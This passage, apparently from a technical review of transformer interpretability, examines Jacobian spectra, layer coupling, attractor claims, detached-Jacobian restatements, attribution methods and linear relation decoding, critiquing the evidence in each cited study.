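The unchanged values for Llama and OLMo differ slightly from the 6.7 and 42 above, which came from a separate calculation. In the untrained OLMo, rescaling N had almost no effect.

Removing N raises the effective rank about sixfold in every trained model. In OLMo, this nearly restores the untrained network's value, though the ceiling of 512 could hide a larger gap. In Llama and Gemma, the effective rank stays far below the untrained value, at 45 out of 4,096 and 39 out of 2,560 respectively. The blocks are normal once N is removed, so the eigenvalues and the axes they act along account for much of the collapse by themselves. The claim that removing non-normality "largely dissolves the bottleneck" fits OLMo better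 than Llama or Gemma.

Two control experiments show that the structure of N matters as well as its norm. When Fernando and Guitchounts replaced N with a random matrix of the same norm, the effective rank rose to 216 in Llama and 349 in OLMo. When they kept N but replaced Q with random axes, the effective rank stayed low in Llama, at 16.5, but rose to 305 in OLMo. OLMo's low effective rank therefore depends on how the axes of successive blocks align, and Llama's depends on this much less.

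Fernando and Guitchounts ran each block on a single token, which affects the MLP's Jacobian as well as attention's. In the full model, the MLP receives the residual stream plus what attention adds from the context. In the isolated block, attention can add information only from the token itself. The MLP's derivative is exact, but it is taken at a state the model didn't reach on that text. The measurements describe how Llama's weights act on plausible vectors, but they are a less reliable guide to how a perturbation travels through a sentence.

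### Alignment between layers

In a study of 38 open language models, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models*, kept the context in place. They computed each block's Jacobian at individual tokens, without the skip connection, on prompts from six benchmarks, and asked whether different blocks stretch the same directions. Suppose U_j and V_j contain the leading output and input directions of block j. If block i has the same ones, then the matrix

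U_jᵀ J_i V_j

is diagonal, with the singular values of block i along the diagonal. In trained models it was close to diagonal for many pairs of blocks. In models with random weights it was diagonal only when i and j were the same block, which is true of any matrix.

Models with smaller off-diagonal entries also had higher benchmark scores. A linear fit explained 72% of the variance in scores after Aubry and colleagues excluded models fine-tuned for code or instructions. The measure in this version wasn't normalized, so a model could have small off-diagonal entries just because its Jacobians were small overall. The later version, *Transformer Block Coupling*, corrects for this by dividing the mismatch by the size of the singular values, according to the formula on its poster. This normalized measure, called coupling, still correlated with benchmark scores. Fernando and Guitchounts cite an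 R² of 0.80, and Aubry and colleagues report on their project page that coupling tracks performance more closely than parameter count, depth or embedding size does.

The correlation between coupling and benchmark scores comes from finished models, many of which belong to the same families and share data and training methods. Better training could increase both coupling and scores without either causing the other. Training models to have more coupling and comparing their scores would be a stronger test.

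Fernando and Guitchounts compared the leading output directions of each block with the leading input directions of the next, and found that the overlap was at or near chance in most cases (0.016 in Llama and 0.032 in the trained OLMo). This is compatible with strong coupling, which measures whether blocks share the same leading directions. Suppose that every block reads the same direction v and writes to the same direction u, at right angles to v. The coupling is then perfect, but the overlap between what one block writes and what the next reads is zero.

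This difference greatly affects growth. If each block adds half of what it reads along v and writes it along u, 32 blocks lengthen a vector along v about 16 times. If each block writes it back along v instead, they lengthen the vector 1.5³² times, or about 430,000. Aubry and colleagues' explanation of exponential growth assumes the second case. Llama's low self-alignment without the skip connection suggests that its blocks are closer to the first, although single-token Jacobians aren't enough to determine what happens in context.

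### Lyapunov exponents during training

Farid measured how the Jacobians of transformer blocks change during training, using eleven public checkpoints of Pythia-70M, which has 6 blocks, and six of Pythia-160M, which has 12. He treated each block as a function of the whole residual stream for a 16-token context, so the measurement includes attention between tokens. To find the largest singular value without computing the full matrix, he repeatedly applied the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector, which turns the vector toward the direction that the Jacobian stretches most.

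The coherence in the table below is the logarithm of the whole stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the same logarithms for the separate blocks. It compares how much the stack stretches its most sensitive direction with the maximum possible given the stretching of each block. A value of 1 means that each block's most stretched output direction lines up with the next block's most sensitive input direction.

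| Mean over eight prompts | Pythia-70M, start → end | Pythia-160M, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of a single block, beyond the growth of the activation | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per block | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

At the end of training, an average block of Pythia-70M can stretch a perturbation about ten times as much as the activation grows, compared with twice as much at the start. Stretching across the whole stack hardly rises with it. In Pythia-160M, an exponent of 0.58 per block over 12 blocks means that the stack stretches its most sensitive direction about a thousandfold. If the blocks had lined up perfectly, the factor would have been more than 10¹³. In Pythia-70M, the stack's exponent settled in under 3% of training, while the exponents of the blocks were still rising at the last checkpoint.

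This fits the near-chance overlap between successive blocks in Llama, and the evidence here comes from real contexts. But the models are tiny by current standards, and eight prompts of 16 tokens are a small sample. The largest singular value also measures only worst-case growth, so it doesn't show how much a typical perturbation grows.

### Attention and finite perturbations

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, analyzed the sublayers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 separately. The largest singular value of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 at every layer, and the mean squared stretch of a random perturbation was above 1 in all but the first few layers. Both grew toward the end of the network. Normalization acts against this growth because it makes the perturbation reaching the MLP much smaller when the residual stream has a large norm.

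For attention, they estimated the largest singular value over the whole sequence, and it grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues attribute all amplification beyond the weight matrices to changes in the attention weights, arguing that averaging tokens with fixed weights can't stretch anything. This is true of each output token, but not of the sequence as a whole. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first one, changing that token changes all 100 outputs equally, so the total change in the output is √100 = 10 times as long as the change in the input. Copying alone can therefore produce the square-root growth. It could also account for part of the stretching Farid measured in single blocks, up to a factor of four for 16 tokens.

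Jaca and colleagues also checked how far the linear approximation holds by moving one token's vector by a small amount r and measuring the displacement at later layers. The displacement grew quickly in the first layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank at the end. In the middle layers, it was proportional to r raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where a purely linear response would give 1. When r was small enough, the displacement stopped falling with r because 16-bit rounding error dominated.

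This supports using Jacobians for small perturbations of a real forward pass. The fit tests whether doubling the perturbation doubles the displacement, and the displacement was roughly the size the separate Jacobians would suggest. The fit doesn't test whether the displacement goes in the direction a Jacobian predicts, or establish that the approximation works for the larger changes researchers use to alter a model's behavior.

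### Return after a perturbation

Some studies go beyond spectra and use the vocabulary of attractors. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for attractors in Llama 3.1 8B by moving the residual stream to new points and tracking where it went. They found the plane in which activations from 1,000 text samples, taken at all depths, vary most, and laid a grid over it, typically of 10 by 10 points. For one prompt, a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, they replaced the activation entering a block with the vector for each grid point in turn and ran the model from there.

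The trajectories returned toward the original path after replacements at blocks 7, 15 and 23, but often ended far from it after replacements at the first and last blocks. Fernando and Guitchounts call the return attractor-like and suggest that the model may be correcting its own errors.

The replacement vectors make this hard to interpret. A grid point fixes two coordinates and sets the other 4,094 to their averages, which erases almost everything else the activation contained about the prompt. A return within the plane therefore shows only that later blocks restore the two coordinates to values typical of their depth, not that the model recovers this prompt's original state, as an attractor for a memory would. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not represent the response to subtler changes, and propose adding noise or swapping in activations from other inputs.

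Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open models. Layers that routinely cancel part of what the previous layer added might also cancel part of an artificial displacement. This could explain some of the return even if the network as a whole does not converge toward any state.

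The same 2025 study reports that individual coordinates of the residual stream trace "unstable periodic orbits". Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each coordinate against its rate of change over the 64 sublayers and counted an average of about 10.7 rotations. But any quantity that goes up and down tends to circle in such a plot, because it rises whenever its rate of change is positive. Also, a periodic orbit usually means a path that repeats under a fixed rule, but here the rule changes at every sublayer.

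### Directions that converge in vision transformers

The strongest claims about attractors concern image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens, together with a class token that summarizes the image and sometimes a few extra "register" tokens. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer. DINOv2's activations get longer with depth, so they can't settle at a point. The paper therefore scales every activation to length one and studies only its direction.

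The directions turned steadily toward their final values and changed little in the late layers. Images of the same class ended up close together. After a small perturbation, the direction moved back toward the original path on average. Sensitivity to perturbations varied between tokens, and the class token became more sensitive in the late layers.

Growing activations can produce this kind of return by themselves. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a perturbation moves it sideways by 1, which changes its direction by 5.7°. If the skip connection carries the displacement along unchanged while the activation grows to length 40, the difference in direction shrinks to 1.4° without any block correcting it. The perturbation loses influence because later sublayers normalize their input, but vector addition explains this loss as well as an attractor does.

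The effect of depth on patch tokens should help decide between these explanations, but Jacobs and colleagues describe it in two incompatible ways. According to the caption of the relevant figure, sensitivity is lower when more layers remain, so early perturbations fade most, which would suggest damping. According to the main text, it is lower for later perturbations. Activations that grow with depth would cause that without damping, because a perturbation of fixed size rotates a longer vector less.

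For each kind of token, Jacobs and colleagues also fitted a single linear map to the layer-by-layer path of the average direction. The maps' eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle and close to 1, which they interpret as weak contraction. But the maps are fitted to averages, and a direction that changes slowly from layer to layer will produce eigenvalues near 1 regardless of the individual blocks' Jacobians.

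Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to fixed points. They divided the twelve-block version of DINOv2 into two to four groups of consecutive blocks. For each group, they trained one new block that, applied repeatedly, had to reproduce the activations of every original layer in the group. The replacement reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet classification with two blocks and 83.0% with three, against 84.5% for the original. It lost more on image segmentation, scoring 43.0 with three blocks against the original's 47.5.

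Repeating one block lets the same Jacobian act more than once, which fixed-point analysis needs and ordinary transformers don't allow. This condition is only partly met, because each block also receives a learned signal for the layer it is imitating, so the update still changes somewhat from step to step. In one comparison, that signal raised accuracy by 2.5 points. Each block also repeats for only a few steps. Like the switching systems that Smith and colleagues trained alongside recurrent networks, the repeated blocks form a new network, whose fixed points need not explain the original. The study's dynamical analysis follows DINOv2's own trajectories, and a natural next step would be to search for fixed points of the repeated blocks.

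### What spectra leave out

Eigenvalues, singular values, effective rank and self-alignment stay the same if one rotates the axes of the residual stream in the same way at every layer. They describe the shape of a transformation but not what its directions represent. Two models could have identical spectra even if one used its seven most amplified directions for grammar and the other used them for the topic of the text.

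The spectra of recurrent networks had the same limitation. In the sentiment networks, an eigenvalue close to one showed only that some direction stored information for a long time. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to test actual words to learn what it stored.

Fernando and Guitchounts come closest to such a step in a test of individual coordinates. They linked each coordinate of Llama, OLMo and Gemma to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly across the 1,000 samples, then divided the network into communities. In the trained OLMo, coordinates linked to many communities affected the next layer more than coordinates linked to few at 24 of 32 blocks. In the untrained OLMo, no block showed this effect. Llama showed it at 16 of 32 blocks, but Gemma showed it at only 4 of 42 and the reverse at 13. The typical difference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation in OLMo and half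 that in Llama. The test ranks coordinates by their influence, but what they represent remains unknown.

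## Exact linear restatements of a single forward pass, and their use for attribution

Some researchers connect a transformer's directions to words using detached Jacobians, which they compute by holding attention weights, normalization factors and activation gates constant. Multiplying a prompt's token embeddings by these Jacobians gives the model's output exactly, but only for that prompt. Holding the same quantities constant also lets researchers divide an output among the tokens or components that produced it, which is known as attribution.

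### From image denoisers to language models

The idea is simplest in networks that remove noise from images. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019) built such networks from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, and used no constant terms (biases). Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output. It follows, as Golden explains in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, that the network's true Jacobian at an image x, multiplied by x itself, gives the output:

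f(x) = J(x) x

J usually also stays the same when the image changes slightly, because the slope of a ReLU changes only at zero. The same matrix can therefore be used to compute the outputs for x and for nearby images.

Multiplying the true Jacobian of a transformer sublayer by its input leaves out what the sublayer adds, because normalization discards the input's scale. Elhage and colleagues avoided part of this problem by treating attention weights as constants, but by Golden's account they were limited to small models without MLPs or normalization. Golden extended the method to current language models in a paper first titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. That title is less accurate than the newer one because the mapping is exact at one input but not in the neighbourhood around it.

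### Turning each component into a matrix

Golden writes each component as A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x, and holds A at the value it had during the forward pass. The code does this with a "detach" command, which makes automatic differentiation treat A as a constant without changing the model's output.

- With the root mean square held constant, RMSNorm only multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix.
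- With the attention weights held constant, attention is linear in the tokens' vectors.
- In Swish, Golden holds the sigmoid constant. GELU, a similar activation function in Gemma 3, also has the form of x times a gate.
- In a gated MLP, Golden treats the projection that passes through the activation function as the gate, holds it constant and lets the other projection vary.

The skip connections are already linear. Each block is now a single matrix acting on the whole sequence, and multiplying the blocks together gives

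y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i, y is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token, and J⁺_i is the detached Jacobian for that token. In Llama 3.2 3B, each J⁺_i has 3,072 rows and columns. The formula requires linear layers without biases. GPT-2 has biases, so its restatement would also need constant terms.

In the two-number sublayer (h₁ + 10 h₁h₂/(h₁² + h₂²), h₂), the attribution depends on which factor is chosen as the gate. At (1, 7) the root mean square is 5, so the normalized vector is (0.2, 1.4), and the sublayer adds 5 × 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.4 to the first number. If 1.4 is the gate, the first output becomes 2.4 h₁. If 0.2 is the gate, it becomes h₁ + 0.2 h₂. Both expressions give the correct output of 2.4, but the added 1.4 comes entirely from h₁ in the first and entirely from h₂ in the second.

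Neither expression gives the correct output at neighbouring points. When h₂ rises from 7 to 8, the true output falls to 2.23. The first expression predicts no change, and the second predicts a rise to 2.6. The true derivative predicts 2.21.

### Why one matrix restates and another predicts

At x = 2, the detached slope of Swish gave the function's exact value but predicted nearby values poorly, and the true slope did the reverse. The product rule explains why. The derivative of x · sigmoid(x) has two terms:

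sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid′(x)

At x = 2 they are 0.881 and 0.210. The true slope is their sum, and the detached slope is only the first term.

As the step from x = 2 shrinks, the tangent line's error goes to zero relative to the change, but the detached slope still predicts only about 81% of the change. In a full model, a detached Jacobian omits every effect that the input has through attention weights, normalization factors and gates, so it is not just a less precise version of the true Jacobian.

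### What Golden found

Golden tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, as well as Phi 4, OLMo 2 and a few others. In double precision, the detached Jacobians reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, while the error with the true Jacobians was far larger. The detached Jacobians' close match confirms that the code is correct, but it isn't evidence about how the models work, since it follows algebraically for any weights, including random ones.

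The singular values of these matrices depend on what the models learned. Golden measures the dimension of each matrix by its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that one direction accounts for 99% of the sum. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the computation, but this also depends on the embedding. For example, a matrix with singular values 10 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.01, but if the embedding has components 0.1 and 1 along the two input directions, each direction contributes 1 to the output. Rebuilding the output from only the leading singular vectors would test the claim directly.

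Golden also translated the singular vectors into words, matching the input singular vectors to the closest token embeddings and using the model's final matrix to convert the output singular vectors into vocabulary scores. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The input singular vectors gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some words that had no clear connection to the prompt. The output singular vectors gave plausible next words, including "most" and "first".

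The predicted word appears partly because the matrices have low rank. A matrix close to rank one sends nearly every vector to a multiple of the same output direction. If one token's matrix dominates the sum, that direction has to resemble the output, so it decodes to the model's prediction. The second and third singular vectors could be more informative, because the output doesn't determine them. For "The broken", Qwen 3's second output direction gave Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden says that non-English words appear in Qwen's secondary vectors in nearly every example, but places only 38 of the 100 phrases in this category.

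The journal version of *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method layer by layer. The words decoded from early layers are unintelligible, possibly because the decoding applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to layers that may represent the same content along different directions. In a Qwen 3 model that predicts "only" for the Marin prompt, words related to bridges are clear by layer 25, and "only" becomes prominent later. At layer 11 of the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, the two leading singular vectors begin to turn toward those of the last layer. The stable rank of the mapping from the embeddings to a given layer falls steadily with depth, but the stable rank of individual layers has a large peak near the end.

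In a pilot experiment, Golden steered text with a detached Jacobian computed for "The Golden Gate" at an intermediate layer. He multiplied the embeddings of a new prompt by this matrix and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden takes this as validation that the matrix captures semantic content. But a matrix near rank one would add almost the same "Bridge" direction for any prompt, as an ordinary steering vector does. The experiment would be more convincing if the matrix steered the model better than a fixed vector taken from the same phrase.

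Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian changes greatly within a short distance of the prompt, but suggests that this matters little because a model's inputs come from a finite list of token embeddings. This is reasonable if the goal is to restate outputs. But changing one word of a prompt is a large jump in embedding space, and we can't use the old matrix to predict what the model would do with the new word.

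### Relevance propagation

Attribution researchers had been detaching the same quantities for several years. A common requirement in their field is conservation, which means that the scores of all inputs add up to the output they explain. A simple candidate is gradient × input, which gives input x_i the score

R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

where f is usually the logit, the model's score for one possible next token. For a bias-free ReLU network these scores add up to f.

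Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that conservation fails in two components of a transformer. In attention, the total changes by an amount that depends on how the matching scores vary together with the token vectors. In layer normalization, the total almost disappears:

Σ R(x_i) = (1 − Var/(e + Var)) Σ R(y_i)

Here y_i are the outputs of the normalization, Var is the variance of its input, and e is the small constant that prevents division by zero. The cause is that normalization discards the scale of its input, which is also why a sublayer's contribution vanishes when one multiplies its true Jacobian by its input.

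Ali and colleagues' solution was to detach the attention weights and the standard deviation, then compute gradient × input as usual. They derived it from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score backward through the network. At a linear layer, each input receives credit in proportion to what it contributed to each output. At an activation function, LRP usually passes the score through unchanged, which is equivalent to holding the sigmoid in Swish constant. When the gates are also treated the same way, a token's LRP score for a word is the dot product of J⁺_i x_i with that word's output vector, so LRP extracts one number per token from Golden's matrices.

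Other methods conserve the score but divide it differently. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. LRP treats attention weights as constants, so the vectors that determined those weights get no credit. AttnLRP gives half the credit to the attention weights and half to the vectors they multiply, then passes the weights' share back through the softmax. ALTI-Logit treats attention weights as constants, as LRP does, but lists each MLP's output as a separate contribution instead of tracing it back to tokens, so the token scores alone don't add up to the logit.

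Two earlier methods assign credit in other ways. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) takes a first-order Taylor expansion of the softmax and divides the constant term equally among the inputs. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) sends credit through both factors of a product, then rescales the scores because they can become very large at skip connections. For example, when 100 and −99 add up to 1, proportional credit gives them scores of 100 and −99, which still sum to 1 but can change drastically when either number changes slightly.

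### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to show the intermediate steps of a computation, which token scores leave out. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute whose units are supposed to be easier to interpret than neurons. For one prompt, they then hold the attention weights and normalization factors constant, so the input to each unit becomes a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier units. Each term in the sum becomes an edge of the graph.

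Because the substitute doesn't match the MLPs perfectly, the graph also contains error terms, each equal to an MLP's true output minus the substitute's output. With the error terms included, the sums match the model's activations exactly. This would be true of any substitute, even one that always outputs zero, since the error terms would then equal the MLPs' full outputs. The share of the output that depends on error terms is therefore a better measure of the graph's quality than its exactness.

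The graph can't explain why attention went where it did. Suppose a model has to choose between two names from earlier in a sentence, and one attention head puts a weight of 0.95 on the correct name. The graph can show that information about this name passed through the head to the output. But 0.95 is a constant in the graph, so no edge leads to it. If a verb earlier in the sentence determined the choice of name and had no other effect, the verb would be missing from the explanation even though changing it would change the answer. The true derivative includes the verb's effect through the attention weight, but this term can be misleadingly small when the weight is already close to 1.

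### Jet expansions

All these restatements start from one prompt, whereas *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) decomposes the model as a function that can take any prompt. Their preprint, *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024), describes jets as a generalization of Taylor expansions that lets one work with functions rather than vectors. A zeroth-order jet is the function's value at the expansion point, and a first-order jet adds the Jacobian times the deviation from that point.

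Consider a model with two blocks. The second block receives x₀ + x₁, the embedding plus what the first block added, and its nonlinear function γ₂ mixes the two. Chen and colleagues approximate the result by a weighted average of two expansions:

γ₂(x₀ + x₁) ≈ w₀ J^k γ₂(x₀) + w₁ J^k γ₂(x₁)

Here J^k is a jet of order k, the brackets give its expansion point, and both jets are evaluated at x₀ + x₁. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one. Expanding the output stage in the same way gives four paths from input to output: through neither block, only the first, only the second, or both. With L blocks there are 2^L paths, or about 4.3 billion for 32 blocks. Whatever the chosen paths miss goes into a remainder, so the decomposition is exact by definition, as an attribution graph is when its error terms are included.

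The remainder isn't necessarily small. Its size depends on how far each expansion point is from the full sum, and expanding at x₀ leaves a deviation of x₁, which can be large. Chen and colleagues say the remainder generally doesn't vanish at higher orders and that they intend the method as an algebraic rewriting rather than an approximation.

First-order jets can be exact for ReLU units, but only if the weights change with the input. For the inputs 3 and −1, the correct output is 2. The expansion at 3 gives 2 and the expansion at −1 gives 0, so all the weight must go to the expansion at 3. For 1 and −3, the correct output is 0, and all the weight must go to the expansion at −3. Choosing the weights requires knowing the sign of the inputs' sum, so exactness again requires information from the particular run.

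The logit lens is a popular method that applies a model's output stage to an intermediate layer to see which word that layer would predict. Chen and colleagues show that it is a zeroth-order jet, and they extend it to higher orders. In one example with GPT-Neo 2.7B, a first-order expansion had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the model's true logits, and the top word matched at every position. However, they had optimized the weights. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure for logits, because adding the same number to every logit can raise the similarity without changing the probabilities. The logits (101, 100) and (100, 101) favour different words, but their cosine similarity is 0.99995.

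Chen and colleagues also apply the method without prompts. They select short paths through the model, such as the one from the embedding through a single MLP to the output, and evaluate each path for every word in the vocabulary. The resulting tables show which words each path promotes after which others. In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP promotes the ending "-ing". The tables use zeroth-order jets, so they contain no Jacobians.

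Chen and colleagues used the tables to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, which was trained further to make it safer. The chat version scored 0 on a toxicity benchmark, compared with 21.25 for the original, but the weight of toxic word pairs in its tables was only 2% lower (0.03377, compared with 0.03445). On the hardest prompts from another test, its toxicity was 84%, compared with 88% for the original. They conclude that the safety training hid toxic associations rather than erasing them. The results on the hard prompts support this, but the tables alone are weak evidence because safety training may work mainly through attention to longer contexts, which tables of word pairs can't represent.

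### Many decompositions reproduce the same output

The variety of methods leads to an objection: if many decompositions reproduce an output exactly, exactness can't show that any one of them describes how the model produced it. For one token in Llama 3.2 3B, a detached Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries, while reproducing the output vector imposes only 3,072 conditions. One can even write down a solution without looking inside the model. For any shares w_i that add up to one, the matrices

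w_i y x_iᵀ / (x_i · x_i)

reproduce y exactly. Each has rank one or zero, and the shares can credit the output to any tokens one likes. Exactness and low rank together are thus compatible with any division of credit among the tokens.

Unlike these matrices, the frozen restatement follows the model's own operations and uses the same rule for every prompt, which removes most of the freedom but not all of it. In the two-number example, a researcher could still give the credit for the addition to h₁ or to h₂. AttnLRP's rule would divide it equally, as would the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added. The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies a certain set of axioms. But to use it, the researcher must decide what an absent input means, and replacing the input with zero can give a different result from replacing it with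 its average.

A second reply is that each restatement can be used to answer a specific question. If we hold the sigmoid in Swish at 0.881 and change the input from 2 to 2.1, the output is 1.850. The frozen restatement gives each token's exact contribution when attention, normalization and gates are held fixed. This is useful for finding which information an attention head copied. It can't show which words made the head attend there, because it holds the attention fixed.

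Researchers can also test an attribution against something other than the output it restates. Ali and colleagues added or removed inputs in order of relevance and tracked how the model's output changed, and they report that their method beat existing ones in most tasks. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit had each come out best in earlier evaluations, but nobody had compared ALTI-Logit with LRP. They therefore built a benchmark from sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They divide the difference between the logits of the two verb forms among the words and measure, for example, how much of the positive credit goes to the subject. This holds every method to the same standard, but it assumes that the model relies on the subject. If the model sometimes picks the right form from another cue, such as a nearby noun that happens to agree, a faithful attribution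 would score badly.

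## Intervention experiments with Jacobians taken at particular inputs

A matrix can reproduce an output exactly and still mispredict what happens when an activation changes. Researchers who linearize recurrent networks check for this by changing the input or the state and comparing the network's response with the linear prediction. The same check works in a transformer. The researcher computes a Jacobian at one input, swaps in a different activation, runs the remaining layers and compares the result with the Jacobian's prediction.

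### From a subject to its attribute

When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it has to get from a representation of the person to a representation of the instrument. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez and colleagues asked whether one affine function could do this for every musician. Let s be the residual-stream vector at the last token of the subject ("Davis") in some middle layer, and let F(s) be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the next word, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Near a known subject s₀,

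F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W (s − s₀)

where W is the true Jacobian of F at s₀. It spans many layers and links two token positions, so every effect it describes passes through attention.

Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian and the constant F(s₀) − W s₀ for eight examples of a relation and averaged each of them. Writing W and b for the averages, their formula for a new subject is

F(s) ≈ β W s + b

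They introduced the factor β, a single number for the whole model (2.25 for GPT-J), because W predicts changes that are too small. Along the straight line between two subjects, the real change was on average 2.5 times the predicted one for the sport an athlete plays, and 4.3 times for the birthplace that a name suggests. They attribute the underestimate to normalization, which stops changes in the length of a vector from reaching later layers.

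Normalization alone probably can't explain factors this large. For two vectors of equal length that are 60° apart, the derivative of the normalization captures 75% of the change between them, so a factor of 1.33 would correct for it. A factor of 2.5 would require an angle of more than 100°, which seems unlikely for two athletes. Saturation could account for the rest. If the model's prediction is confident for each real subject, small changes there have little effect on the output, which changes more steeply between subjects. Averaging also shrinks W, because the parts that differ among the eight Jacobians partly cancel.

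The final normalization discards the length of the predicted vector, so β affects the prediction only by giving W s more weight relative to b. Averaged over all relations, the formula's top word matched the model's 43% of the time with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25.

Hernandez and colleagues call this match rate faithfulness. They measured it for 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right, and it exceeded 60% for almost half of them. For capital cities it was between 84% and 87%, depending on the prompt's wording. A linear regression did worse, which is understandable because it learns from only eight pairs of vectors, while each Jacobian also gives the model's response to a small change in any of 4,096 directions.

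Linear methods failed almost completely on other relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched it on more than 6% of them. The relations with the worst results tended to have people or companies as answers, and the researchers suggest that the model can't linearly encode such a large range of possible answers at a single layer.

They also applied the formula to 11,891 prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked for the fact again. GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the vector at the subject's last mention, gave it 54% of the time, so the fact was still present in that vector. This doesn't show that the formula describes what the model does in such prompts, because the model's own output was different.

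### Editing the subject

The formula also predicts how to change an answer. To turn "trumpet" into "guitar", Hernandez and colleagues took the final vector o′ that the model produces for a guitarist and added

Δs = W† (o′ − o)

to the subject's vector. W† is an approximate inverse of W that uses only its largest singular values, because dividing by the tiny ones would swamp the useful part of the edit. The constant b cancels, as it does whenever a Jacobian describes the difference between two runs. They then ran the remaining layers of the real model and counted a success if its top word was the new answer.

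The edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, about as often as inserting the guitarist's own vector. Across relations, edit success correlated with faithfulness at 0.84. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions W picks out, and that they are not merely correlated with the answer.

The success of the edits is weaker evidence about distances. With β = 2.25, the formula calls for an edit only 44% as long as the one the researchers used, but they found that they had to magnify it to get good results. A large push in roughly the right direction can change the top word, which may be why edits succeeded more often than the formula predicted the model's answers. The researchers also chose the layer and the number of singular values separately for each relation to maximize edit success.

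Edits in late layers worked poorly, and so did inserting the other subject's vector. By those layers, attention has already copied information about the original subject to later tokens, so changing the subject's vector no longer removes it.

### Word forms

Both W s and b contribute to the prediction, in proportions that depend on the relation. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) tested W s alone on a collection of word pairs. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as a noun and its plural, W s alone matched GPT-J's top word 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the full formula. For the other relations, such as those between countries and capitals, the figures were 40% and 61%.

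A Jacobian times its own activation omits what a normalized sublayer adds, but W s works without b here because the Jacobians come from other subjects. If s̄ is the average vector of those subjects, W s includes W (s − s̄), the predicted effect of whatever distinguishes the new subject from them. For word forms, this difference determines most of the answer. Questions about an object's colour have only a few plausible answers, and b can make these more likely whatever the object is. In Llama-7B, W s alone scored 19% on colours, adding b to the subject's vector scored 45%, and the full formula scored 70%.

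Xia and Kalita found a smaller gap for plurals in other languages. Across German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, W s scored 56% and the full formula 68%. They tested only prediction, not edits.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

Attribution patching provides a more quantitative test. It approximates activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two similar prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records the change in a score M, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

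If a is the original activation and δ is the difference between the two runs, attribution patching predicts

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M is a Jacobian with a single row, since M is one number. One backward pass computes it for every component. Researchers can then perform some of the real swaps to measure the error.

The agreement between predicted and real effects varies a great deal. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for individual connections between components and found an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and the paper concludes that the method overestimates effects by a factor of two. But a regression in the opposite direction would have a slope of 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, and by the same reasoning the method would underestimate effects by a factor of two. The correlation is too weak to support either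 conclusion. For one connection with an unusually high predicted effect, the effect levelled off as the activation was moved gradually to its new value, so the gradient did overestimate that one.

### Saturated attention and cancellation

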